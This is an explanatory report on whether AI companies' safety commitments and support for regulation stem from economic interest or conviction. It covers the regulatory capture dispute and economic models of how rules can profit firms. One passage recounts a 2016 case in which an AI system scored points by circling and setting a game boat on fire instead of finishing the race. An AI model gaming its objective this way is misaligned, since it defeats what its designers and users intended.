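# Are AI companies' safety commitments driven by economic interest or by conviction?

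## What are the two camps, and what does the capture argument claim?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of them publish policies that restrict what they will build or release, and some also ask governments for regulation. A "safety commitment" is a company's public promise or policy to limit its own conduct to reduce AI risk, or its public support for a law that would do so. Many investors, several other technology companies and much of the Trump administration want few AI-specific rules. People on each side say that the other side's principles are driven by its financial interests.

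Critics usually accuse the companies that ask for rules of regulatory capture, which means bending regulation toward the interests of the regulated industry, or of some firms in it, and away from the public's. The conservative commentator Erick Erickson gives an example in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). He writes that US airlines took control of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that regulated them, and that the board never approved a new major interstate airline in 40 years. Most of the disputed AI rules do not exist yet, so critics of the AI companies are usually talking about firms that shape a rule before anyone enforces it. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, rejects the word "capture" because big business created the rules and so already controls them.

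A company can also profit from safety through competitive positioning, which means using safety policies or policy stances to win customers, staff, investors or an edge over rivals. This can work even if every bill fails. Critics often conflate it with regulatory capture. According to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*, the investor and presidential adviser David Sacks thinks Anthropic is "cynically positioning itself as the pro-regulation company" to get policies that would help it and stifle newcomers.

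### The two camps

The popular labels for the two camps come from their extremes. *Should we be afraid of AI?* (Ingram, 2025) describes "AI doomers", who think dangerous AI is close, and "effective accelerators", or e/acc, who expect AI to solve humanity's problems and want to press ahead. Most people who fight over AI bills hold milder views. The accelerationist camp wants AI developed fast and with few AI-specific rules. The regulation camp wants binding safety rules on advanced AI, and some of its members also want development slowed or paused. Each camp is a coalition whose members want different things.

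Open-source developers are a large part of the accelerationist camp. They mainly fear that licensing or approval rules would make it impossible to release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Investors have a broader objection. In *Replay 2025* (Horowitz, Andreessen and colleagues, 2026), two of Silicon Valley's best-known venture capitalists talk with Sacks about "permissionless innovation", roughly the freedom to launch a product without first asking an official. The camp also includes China hawks, who think any delay at home helps Beijing. Sacks made that argument in August 2026, warning that an approval agency would handicap the United States against a China that would not accept the same constraints. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, answers that China already has stricter laws than the US on data labelling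 and on identifying AI-generated content.

Few of these people oppose all rules. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wants product liability, the law under which injured customers can sue a manufacturer, to discipline AI developers. Hawkishness toward China doesn't cleanly separate the camps either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants America to stay ahead, and like the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley, he opposes selling advanced US chips to China. Yet Semafor reported that the Trump administration saw Anthropic as a drag on the American lead.

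The regulation camp divides over how much a government should be able to do:

- Pause advocates want development slowed or halted, and some want a ban on the most advanced systems. They have little reason to trust companies that are building those systems, even companies that publish warnings about them. The proposal to "pace the frontier" that some AI executives took up in 2026 is much milder than a ban.
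- Supporters of testing rules want someone to examine a model before its release. 高 (2026), in *分散还是集中？*, a survey of the dispute for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, sets out two versions. In June 2026 Amodei proposed mandatory tests with a government power to block a dangerous model, on the pattern of aircraft certification. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body that the industry would fund and federal officials would supervise, modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers.
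- Transparency advocates ask for less. They want developers to publish their safety procedures and test results, and they leave the decision to release with the company.

One company can move between these positions. In October 2025 Anthropic's executives mainly defended a transparency law, and one of them said he hoped to avoid restrictions like those placed on nuclear energy. Eight months later Amodei was asking for a power to stop releases. Anthropic's critics can call that escalation, while its defenders can say the models had become more dangerous.

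Views on open weights don't divide neatly between the two camps either. In July 2026 Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, published a letter supporting open-weight models, and Nvidia, Meta and IBM also signed it. OpenAI and Google joined later, and 高 notes that Anthropic was the only leading frontier lab that did not. Many people who want regulation are also suspicious of the labs. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no rules, but also asks readers not to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

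### How the accusation developed

In September 2023, critics suspected self-interest mainly in the companies that resisted rules. Lazzaro (2023) made the case against them that month in *The not-so-subtle self-interest behind tech warnings not to 'stifle innovation'*. In *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree* (Taylor, 2023), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that years of obstruction by the technology industry had left governments unprepared, with officials "running around like headless chickens".

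Within weeks two prominent AI researchers turned the suspicion on the companies warning of danger. One was Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and once taught OpenAI's Sam Altman. Altman and some 375 others had signed a letter that May about the risk of extinction from AI. In late October Ng told The Australian Financial Review that the fear was exaggerated and that licensing AI was "colossally dumb". SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) quotes his explanation that certain big firms dislike competing with free, open models, and so they are "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, which did not fit a big-tech conspiracy.

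Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Hassabis, Altman and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and predicted that, if their campaigns succeeded, "a small number of companies will control AI". Meta was then among the largest developers of open models, so the rules LeCun feared would have applied to his own employer. Two days later, Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of this and that DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture. According to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*, he spoke mostly about the risks themselves. He listed near-term harms such as misinformation, misuse by bad actors, and the long-term problem of keeping very capable systems under control, and he wanted the discussion to begin well before the dangers arrived. His answer explains why someone might sincerely want regulation, but it doesn't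 address LeCun's prediction about who would end up in control.

The dispute reached the White House in October 2025. Earlier that year, Congress had considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Amodei opposed the moratorium as "too blunt", and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Anthropic then backed SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* notes that no other major AI company publicly supported the bill, though OpenAI said after it passed that it could "live with it".

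On 13 October Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published a speech titled *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He called current AI systems "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and said that some people were spending enormous sums to persuade the public otherwise. He said he was "deeply afraid", but asked only that the public force companies to share data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", answered the next day in a post on X, quoted in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). He said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt startups.

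Clark called the attack "perplexing". He told Bloomberg that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had supported SB 53 only because Congress had not acted. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine, and said that thresholds would protect startups. A week later, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) wrote that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers. The exemption is the stronger reply, because it also protects startups that train their own models and compete with Anthropic instead of buying from it.

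Sacks renewed the charge in August 2026 on an episode of *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts. He had by then left the czar's post and was advising the president on science and technology. The investor Gavin Baker said he had heard from several people that Amodei expected Anthropic to become perhaps "the only private company in the world". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker also blamed Amodei for the public's dislike of AI. Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that Amodei attributed this dislike to "a crisis of trust" in companies and governments.

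Amodei wrote that concentrating AI in a few chosen hands or distributing it widely is a false choice. He argued that fair institutions can spread power, much as courts protect weak people better than mobs do. Anthropic tries to design regulatory proposals that slow the frontier companies and help smaller competitors, through exemptions and through tests that are stricter for the leading models. He conceded that AI tends to concentrate power but attributed this to the cost of computing. Open-weight models would therefore leave power concentrated but shift it toward whoever has the most chips.

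Two days later Sacks replied in nine points. By 高's account, he accused Amodei of attacking a straw man, since critics had never opposed all regulation. He cited the economist George Stigler's theory of capture, in which an industry with concentrated interests and ample resources comes to dominate its own rules while the public stays scattered and unorganised. He said Anthropic understood this well, pointing out that it had hired several former Biden officials, built a large government-affairs department and assembled a network of allied groups. He called pre-release approval "a DMV for AI", after the American motor-vehicle offices known for queues. Sacks summarised the disagreement by saying that Amodei thought frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while his own side thought it "too powerful to centralize".

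In September he also challenged the labs to simply agree not to build superintelligence if they feared it, and to stop asking for a waiver of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". The obvious reply is that a company that slows down alone may just hand the lead to a less careful rival.

### Three versions of the claim

People use "capture" to describe at least three different accusations, and Ng, LeCun, Sacks and the newspaper columnists are not all making the same one. A company could be guilty of one but not another.

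**The companies are insincere.** On this view, executives invent or exaggerate dangers they don't believe in. Business Insider reported Ng as saying that big technology companies were lying about some risks to shut down competition, and the term "fear-mongering" suggests the same. Hinton, who left Google and has no company to protect, also fears extinction, which counts against the idea that corporations made up that fear. Any given chief executive could still be exaggerating.

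**The companies are sincere, but their interests bias their beliefs.** Someone who has worked at a frontier lab for years and owns part of it may honestly conclude that the world needs careful people to run frontier labs. Sacks came close to this argument in August 2026, when he traced the public's fear to a small elite who think only they are enlightened enough to steer the technology. Clark writes that he came to his views "reluctantly", after a decade of watching larger models do things he had not expected. A sympathetic reader will see a man persuaded by evidence, while a sceptic will note that he spent those ten years among colleagues whose careers depended on the same conclusion. The claim applies equally to investors who sincerely believe in open competition and hold shares in the companies that would benefit. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) raised the question of hypocrisy for both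 sides, citing White House officials who came from wealthy technology circles and a company that says it fears AI while raising billions to advance it.

**One version of the capture argument is that the rules AI companies want favour them, whatever their motives.** Joe Lonsdale is proud of having invested in Anthropic but still warns that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI want could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, goes further and argues that Anthropic must keep the oligopoly it already has unless its revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate. Even if that is right, it shows that Anthropic has a motive to seek regulation, but it doesn't show that Anthropic acts on it.

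Whether a rule is good for the public is also a separate question. A law can be worth having even if it favours its sponsors, and sponsors who are sincere can still write a bad law. Kahn compares AI with restaurants. Large chains probably find food-safety rules easier to meet than small owners do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and its diners are better off with the rules.

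### Two meanings of "political values"

People who reject the economic explanation often say that a company acts on its political values, an ambiguous phrase that can mean left-right ideology. Amodei publicly supported Kamala Harris, and Sacks also accused Anthropic of making "woke AI". 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* treats that accusation as the reason for Amodei's October 2025 statement, which cited a study by the conservative Manhattan Institute that found Anthropic's main model less biased than most competitors'. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* mentions two other sources of friction with the administration: Amodei's absence from a presidential dinner for technology executives and Anthropic's reported refusal to let federal law enforcement use its models for domestic surveillance.

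The phrase can also mean a moral belief about what AI might do and what its makers owe everyone else. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that humanity is entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", and doubts that its institutions are mature enough for the power they are about to receive. Conservatives and progressives alike can accept or reject that view.

The two meanings, ideology and moral belief, need separate tests. Evidence about ideology includes party donations, endorsements, hiring, and whether a company's positions change when a different party takes office. Evidence about moral belief includes what people said before they had much to sell. In December 2016 Clark and Amodei, both then at OpenAI, published a post about an AI system that steered a boat in a video game. The boat never finished the race because the system could score more points by circling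 and repeatedly setting the boat on fire. Amodei said at the time that it explained the safety problem. The post is evidence of an early interest in that problem, though someone can be interested in misbehaving software without supporting a particular law.

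## How can safety laws and safety promises profit a company?

A company can profit from a safety rule it asks for, even though obeying the rule costs money. The rule may cost competitors more, keep new ones out or let the whole industry charge higher prices. A voluntary promise can also raise profits by winning customers and staff or by persuading legislators not to act. Economists worked out most of this by studying oil, trucking and pollution, decades before the dispute over AI laws.

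### Why an industry might want regulation

George Stigler, the economist whom Sacks cited against Amodei, treated regulation as something that industries buy from politicians in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He wrote that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which "is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Many economists at the time assumed instead that governments regulate to protect the public, though sometimes badly. People now associate Stigler's theory with the phrase "regulatory capture", but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used it in the article.

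The most useful part of Stigler's theory for the AI dispute is his explanation of why industries with political power usually don't ask for cash. A subsidy attracts new companies, and the old ones have to share it with them. American oil refiners therefore preferred import quotas, which cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, though by Stigler's figures $2.5 billion in cash would have been just as attractive to the industry. Limits on entry avoid this problem by keeping new companies out, and Stigler predicted that every industry or occupation with enough political power would seek them. He pointed to American trucking, where the number of federally licensed carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to 16,000 in 1959 while their freight traffic grew immensely.

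In AI, the closest equivalent would be a licence that a developer must obtain before training or releasing a model. A law that only requires developers to publish their safety procedures can still impose costs, but it fits Stigler's theory less well because it gives officials no power to turn newcomers away.

Stigler thought a scattered public would rarely stop an industry from getting favours like these. Voters would have to study many rules to find the harmful ones, while the industry can offer a political party the votes and money it needs. He guessed that concentrated industries can invest more in lobbying, which would help the few companies that train frontier models. By the same reasoning, any other organised group with a lot at stake would also have an advantage over the public, including investors who want no AI rules at all.

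Stigler also noticed that small companies often fare better in politics than in the market. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of the oil they processed each day and the largest only 3.8 percent. So exemptions for small firms are a normal result of political bargaining, and a big company may accept one simply to get a law passed.

His best example is the railroads' fight against trucks. Before 1925, trucks worked almost entirely within cities. By 1930, they carried about 4 percent of freight between cities. The railroads used state regulation to hold them back. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more. A truck that ran between two stations competed with the train, though it did no more damage to the road than any other truck of its weight.

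Stigler then compared truck weight limits across the states in the early 1930s. Trucks competed best with trains on short trips, so he expected stricter limits where the average rail journey was short, and he found them. He also found looser limits in states with better roads and in states with many farm trucks, whose owners wanted to carry heavy loads. Together these factors explained about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks, where road quality had no clear effect.

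The railroads' success shows that an established industry can turn a rule with a real public purpose against its rivals. The weight limits may still have been a good idea, since heavy trucks do break up weak roads. The comparison with AI is loose because railroads didn't have to obey truck weight limits. An AI company that backs a testing law has to pass the tests itself, so it needs a gain large enough to cover the cost of complying.

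Stigler's general claim is stronger than his evidence. He also tested whether states licensed occupations earlier where those occupations were larger and more concentrated in cities. Fewer than half of the results were statistically significant. Those all went in the direction he expected, but he admitted that the results were "not robust". A ProMarket essay marking the article's fiftieth anniversary lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

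The economist Sam Peltzman offers a milder version, which Conversable Economist (2022) summarises. Peltzman accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still weaken competition. American drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large companies can afford much more easily than small companies. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to close. Peltzman's version is easier to defend than Stigler's, but it offers weaker support to critics of AI regulation, because it implies only that a safety law probably weakens competition somewhat and leaves open whether the added safety is worth it.

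### Bootleggers and Baptists

Industries seldom cite their own profits when they ask for protection. In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined a US government council that reviewed proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics, but many of them already knew it. He was more surprised that industry representatives didn't always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared he would get rid of them.

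Yandle explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) using laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to shut for the day. Politicians can then help the bootleggers while talking only about morality. Yandle also cites a much older example, a clause that London's weavers got into Magna Carta requiring cloth throughout the kingdom to have the dimensions of London cloth.

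The bootleggers and the Baptists don't have to conspire or even meet, and the Baptists can be sincere. That many supporters believe in a law is therefore weak evidence about whether someone else profits from it, and such profit doesn't discredit the believers. Yandle called his theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), though by then other scholars had used it to explain subjects as different as antitrust law and the North American Free Trade Agreement.

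The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea of "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an essay published by his venture capital firm, a16z. In his account, the Baptists truly believe that AI could destroy humanity, while the bootleggers are opportunists who would profit from rules that shield them from competitors. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying on a podcast that July that big companies "basically want a government-protected cartel". He expected regulation to produce a business that nobody could enter without "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people".

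Andreessen accepts that many people who fear AI are honest, which is more than some of his allies concede. But the analogy is imperfect, because bootleggers ignore liquor laws and so lose nothing from a Sunday closing, while an AI company would have to comply with an AI law. Yandle's two groups also consist of different people, whereas an AI executive can both own a large stake in a company and worry about what it is building. Calling that executive a bootlegger assumes that the motive is profit.

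Opponents of regulation can form the same kind of coalition. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) argues on principle that courts should apply existing general law to AI, and that statutes written for one technology tend to protect big companies and discourage experiments. Investors in AI startups would save money if legislators took his advice. In a later essay about its political programme, a16z divided the groups that favour regulation into idealists who think they are protecting the public and opportunists who know they are protecting market share. The firm said its purpose was to stand up for "builders and innovators", many of whom run companies it funds.

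### How a company can gain from a rule it must obey

A company that must obey a rule can still profit if the rule hurts its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares it with predatory pricing, in which a large company sells at a loss until its competitors leave the market. Predatory pricing is risky because the company loses money at once and may never recover it. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if no competitor closes. The paper gives the example of a mandatory product standard that keeps rivals out and costs the dominant company almost nothing.

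Their model has one dominant company and many small competitors. A rule raises the small companies' costs, so they sell less and the market price goes up. The dominant company gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. If it keeps its output constant, their condition implies that:

price rise = c ÷ (1 + d ÷ (s × f))

Here c is the increase in the small companies' cost of producing one more unit, and f is their share of the market. When the price rises, d measures how strongly customers cut back (the elasticity of demand), and s measures how strongly the small companies expand output (their elasticity of supply).

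Suppose a rule adds $1 to the small companies' cost per unit. They have a quarter of the market, customers' sensitivity to price (d) is 0.5, and the small companies' sensitivity to price (s) is 2. The price then rises by 50 cents, and the dominant company profits if the rule adds less than 50 cents to its own average cost. If customers are four times as sensitive to price, the price rises by only 20 cents. If d stays at 0.5 but the small companies have just 5 percent of the market, it rises by about 17 cents. A company that already has most of the market therefore has little to gain from burdening its competitors, because they hardly affect the price.

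Much of the cost of complying with an AI safety law would be fixed, meaning it wouldn't depend on how much a developer sells. A small company and a large one may need the same documents and some of the same tests and lawyers. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) shows that a company can profit from higher fixed costs even if it pays as much as its rivals, or more.

A rule that raises every company's costs can still raise the survivors' profits if it drives out a competitor. In an invented example, each company in a market would earn $144 million a year before fixed costs if there were four of them, $225 million if there were three and $400 million if there were two. Each company's fixed costs are $150 million a year, so three can survive, and each makes a profit of $75 million. A new rule then raises each company's fixed costs to $225 million. Three companies would now only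 break even, so one leaves. The remaining two each make $175 million after paying the full cost of the rule, more than double their earlier profit.

In most standard models of competition among a few companies, a company can profit by lobbying for a costly rule that drives out a competitor, because losing one competitor matters more when there are fewer of them. The company must also survive the rule itself. Hviid and Olczak argue that its rivals would expect it to, since a company that planned to leave the market would have no reason to lobby for the rule. In their model, a less efficient company can even drive out a more efficient one, provided the difference isn't too large. They warn officials that a company arguing for a costly rule may look public-spirited when it is hoping for fewer competitors.

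But a rule that raises some producers' profits can also benefit consumers, as Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz point out in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (1984). They suggest asking whether a rule could plausibly raise rivals' costs and earn its supporters monopoly profits. If it couldn't, the economic explanation fails, though that doesn't prove the rule serves the public. If it could, either private profit or the public interest might explain the rule. They also noted that hardly anyone had tested which mattered more in practice.

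### A worked example

The following example applies these ideas to a safety law for AI developers. All the numbers are invented.

A safety law can profit a large company by driving a smaller competitor out of business. In a hypothetical market, a large AI company sells $1 billion of services a year and makes a $200 million profit, while a small entrant sells $40 million and makes $6 million. A new law requires every developer to run tests and file reports, which costs each of them $10 million a year. The entrant would now lose $4 million a year, so it closes. Half of its customers, worth $20 million in sales, move to the large company, and the rest buy elsewhere or stop buying. The large company keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar after paying for computing, so it gains $12 million. It spends $10 million on compliance and ends up $2 million ahead.

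The large company therefore profits if two things are true:

- The compliance cost is higher than the entrant's profit, so that the entrant closes.
- The compliance cost is lower than the profit that the large company makes on the customers it picks up.

In this example, the large company profits from the rule only if compliance costs between $6 million and $12 million. A cheaper rule doesn't remove the entrant, and a more expensive one costs the large company more than it gains.

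If the law instead exempts small developers, the entrant pays nothing and keeps its customers. The large company still pays $10 million and gains nothing. If the law also raises the cost of each sale, the large company may have to raise its prices, and some of its customers may leave for the entrant. Losing $5 million in sales would cost it another $3 million in profit.

A large company's profit also depends on how many others share the customers that the entrant leaves behind. If three large companies share them, each gains only $4 million and still pays $10 million. Any compliance cost high enough to force the entrant to close is more than $4 million, so none would let the three companies profit from these customers alone.

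| Situation | Profit of each large company | Entrant's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No law | $200 million | $6 million |
| Law covers everyone, one large company | $202 million | 0 (it closes) |
| Law covers everyone, three large companies | $194 million | 0 (it closes) |
| Law exempts small developers | $190 million | $6 million |

The table leaves out prices. If the entrant had been keeping prices down, the large companies could charge more after it left. A price increase of 1 percent would bring each of them $10 million if no customers left, and the three large companies would then come out $4 million ahead. So the critics' case depends heavily on whether small developers keep large companies' prices down.

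A large company may gain little from a law that drives out small competitors. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that the most capable models tend toward natural monopoly because they cost a great deal to train and little to run. Those costs could keep most startups away from the frontier without any law. Behind the frontier, they expected intense competition, including from open-source models. If a small developer there closed, its customers might well choose another cheap or free model. If only a tenth of them moved to the large company in the example, it would gain $2.4 million and still pay $10 million.

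Vipra and Korinek warn that strategic lobbying could deter new companies and that market concentration could lead to more regulatory capture. Yet they want safety standards for the most capable models, partly because customers can't easily punish a company that has few competitors.

An exemption doesn't remove every possible gain either. Suppose the entrant makes $15 million a year, but its profit would fall to $5 million once it grew large enough for the law to apply. It may instead stay small or sell itself to a larger company. Stigler wrote that regulation would often slow the growth of new firms as well as keep others out. The thresholds in AI laws therefore matter a great deal, as does whether they depend on revenue, computing power or something else.

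A frontier company could also use a safety law to gain on its closest rivals, which no small-business exemption protects. Suppose the law requires tests that cost $10 million a year. A company already spending $8 million on those tests would have to spend only $2 million more, while a competitor that does no testing would have to spend the full $10 million and might have to delay its next model. Gaining on such rivals is probably a better reason for a frontier company to want a safety law than getting rid of startups. Amodei's reply to Sacks about protecting small developers doesn't address this motive.

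Puller (2006) studied a related choice in environmental regulation. A company may develop cleaner technology so that regulators will tighten a standard against its rivals. Or it may hold back, because regulators who see that a stricter standard is possible could impose it on everyone, including the company itself. An AI developer that publishes an unusually strict safety policy takes the same risk.

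The $2 million case also has an innocent reading. Without a law, the careful company pays for tests that its competitors skip, so a law would only remove that disadvantage. In some conditions, regulation can benefit everyone. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models AI creators and the specialists who adapt their systems for particular uses. In the model, weak rules that apply only to the specialists can make matters worse, but suitable standards for both groups can lead to more safety and better performance than no regulation would, because each group can rely on the other to do its part. The model is simplified and doesn't show that any actual AI law would work this way, but it does show that a company can profit from a safety rule without hurting its competitors or the public.

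### What a safety promise can earn without a law

In the worked example, voluntary tests that cost $10 million pay for themselves if they bring in about $17 million of extra sales. Studies of pollution list several ways voluntary restraint can pay. Innes and Sam (2008) mention lower liability for future damage, fewer boycotts, fewer costly inspections, and the chance to bring about stricter standards that hurt rivals. AI companies have similar opportunities, and some that chemical companies lack.

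**Business customers** perhaps have the most money to offer. A bank or hospital that buys an AI model can't check everything the model might do, so it has to rely partly on the seller's reputation. If the model leaks patient records or invents a loan policy, the customer will face the complaints. The customer's lawyers and security staff may more readily approve a developer known for careful testing. Much of what makes a model safe also makes it a better product, because customers want software that follows instructions and behaves predictably. This overlap is smaller for the extreme dangers that the regulation camp worries about. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon adds little to its value for a bank.

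**Recruitment** may matter nearly as much, because frontier companies compete for a small number of researchers. Some of these researchers fear the technology and will work on it only for an employer they consider responsible. A credible safety policy helps attract and keep them, possibly for less than a rival would have to pay. The company then also has a reason to honour the policy, since staff who joined because of it might leave if managers dropped it.

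**Legal liability** can give a company reason to run safety tests but also to avoid firm promises. If it is sued for negligence, it can point to its tests as evidence that it took reasonable care. But the other side's lawyers can quote any published promise that it broke. This encourages companies to write policies full of "may" and "where appropriate", which are harder to break and less useful to everyone else.

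**Investors** may pay more for a company that seems less likely to cause a disaster, lose a lawsuit or provoke a ban. But they also want a return on very large investments in computing, which a safety promise threatens if it might delay a profitable model. So a safety policy will probably appeal most to investors if they expect it to prevent scandals without ever stopping a release.

All of these gains depend on customers, staff and investors believing the promise. If every developer can publish the same promise at no cost, it won't help anyone tell careful companies from careless ones. A company that wants to stand out then has to do something more expensive, such as letting outsiders test its models.

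Asking for a safety law can also conflict with a company's marketing of itself as the safe choice. The company loses part of that advantage once the law makes its rivals run the same tests, but the rivals then have to bear the same costs. Which effect is larger depends on whether customers were already paying extra for safety. Critics who accuse a company of doing both for profit need to explain why the law wouldn't weaken its marketing.

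### Promises that keep a law away

A company can also use promises to avoid regulation. In 1995 six of Wall Street's largest securities firms agreed to tighten their own controls on derivatives, and The Wall Street Journal reported that they did so to prevent legal restrictions. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) quote that report at the start of *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, which explains when such a strategy works. They wrote about pollution, but say their basic argument applies more widely.

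The model has three stages. Companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then see these cuts and decide whether to organise and lobby for a law. If they do, companies lobby against them, and the government chooses a rule between what the two sides want. Finally, the companies produce and sell their goods under whatever limits now apply.

Lobbying takes consumers time and money, so companies can head off a strict law by promising something weaker. In a simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, the public values a strict law at $100 million but would have to spend $40 million to get it. A voluntary promise worth slightly more than $60 million to the public would leave it no reason to lobby for the law. The companies would avoid both the strict law and the cost of opposing it.

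It follows that companies should make such promises only when the threat of a law is serious but not overwhelming. If the public can't organise at all, companies have nothing to fear and no reason to promise anything. If the public can organise very easily, companies may have to offer so much that they would rather wait for the law. Between those extremes, a growing threat should produce stronger promises. A burst of AI safety commitments just as legislators take an interest would fit this account, but sincere executives might also be responding to the same alarming news that moved the legislators.

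Maxwell and his colleagues tested their model on 17 toxic chemicals that US companies could release without breaking any federal limit. Releases of these chemicals fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. Releases per dollar of goods shipped were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, and the economists took higher membership as a sign that a law was more likely. They allowed for the possibility that pollution itself affects membership. From 1987, companies also had to publish their releases, which made it much easier for campaigners to find out who was polluting.

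The evidence is consistent with the theory but can't rule out other explanations. The figures begin in 1987, so nobody can compare the fall with the trend before companies had to publish them. Bad publicity may have embarrassed managers or worried customers even where no law was likely. People who join conservation groups may also work for or buy from the companies that cleaned up. Still, the results make it harder to treat every voluntary safety measure as proof of conviction, since companies may restrain themselves most where they have most to fear from a law.

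In the model, a promise strong enough to prevent a law can leave both companies and consumers better off than a fight over the law would. Consumers avoid the cost of campaigning for the law, and they accept the promise only if it is at least as good for them as continuing to fight. The economists also suggest letting companies coordinate their voluntary limits, an idea that later reappeared in the argument about an agreed AI slowdown.

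But the model assumes that the promise is binding, as it would be if a company built a cleaner process into its factories or sold an environmental group the right to decide how it logs a forest. An AI company's leaders can usually rewrite its safety policy. If they weaken it after the campaign for a law has lost momentum, the model's favourable result no longer holds, because the public gets neither the law nor the promise and has to start organising again. The value of a voluntary AI commitment to the public therefore depends largely on how hard it would be for the company to withdraw.

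Companies can also use a voluntary promise to argue against stricter requirements. Maxwell and his colleagues cite Union Carbide, an American chemical company that used its industry's voluntary "Responsible Care" programme as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices. An AI company could similarly point to its tests, filters and published policies and tell legislators that it already does what a law would require. It could also offer its own policy as the model for that law, so that legislators start from limits it is already comfortable with. Even if the tests were excellent and the staff who designed them sincere, that wouldn't settle whether the company alone should decide what counts as passing.

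A company that only wanted to be left alone would have little reason to ask for a strict law. Asking for a weak one is harder to interpret. A company that expects some kind of law anyway might support a weak version to prevent a strict one, or accept federal rules to escape stricter state rules, and still truthfully say that it had supported regulation.

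## What evidence could tell interest from conviction?

A company that fears AI and a company that wants fewer competitors may support the same safety law and give the same reasons for it. Leicht argues in *Anthropic Against Itself* that critics are too suspicious of Anthropic's campaign for transparency. Anyone who believes a technology is dangerous, he says, would expect more information about it to strengthen the case for regulation, "no fearmongering required". A sincere Anthropic would therefore ask for a transparency law, but a cynical Anthropic might too, since the law would place little burden on it. It is just as hard to tell whether investors who oppose the law are acting from interest or conviction.

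Political scientists ran into this difficulty when they studied whether American employers had wanted the welfare state. A business group's public position may show what it wants, or only the best it thinks it can get. Hacker and Pierson (2002) call this the "problem of preferences" in *Business Power and Social Policy*.

Medicare, the public health insurance that Congress created for older Americans in 1965, shows how misleading a public position can be. That February, a representative of the National Association of Manufacturers wrote that industry could strongly support a Republican plan that later became part of the programme. Broockman (2012), in *The "Problem of Preferences"*, concluded from the papers of business groups and congressmen, and from President Johnson's recorded telephone calls, that these groups never truly favoured Medicare. In 1960 businesses and the doctors' association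 had promoted a modest programme for the poor, hoping to head off a larger one. After the Democrats' landslide in 1964 made some law almost certain, Medicare's opponents put forward limited alternatives to the president's bill. This backfired when a committee chairman combined the alternatives with the bill, and Congress passed a much larger programme than the president had proposed.

An AI company that supports a mild law when a strict one looks likely may be doing what those groups did. Opposition can mislead too, because a company that opposes a bill may only want to amend it. Broockman mentions Democrats in Congress who wanted the 2010 health reform but threatened to vote against it unless it included a public insurance option.

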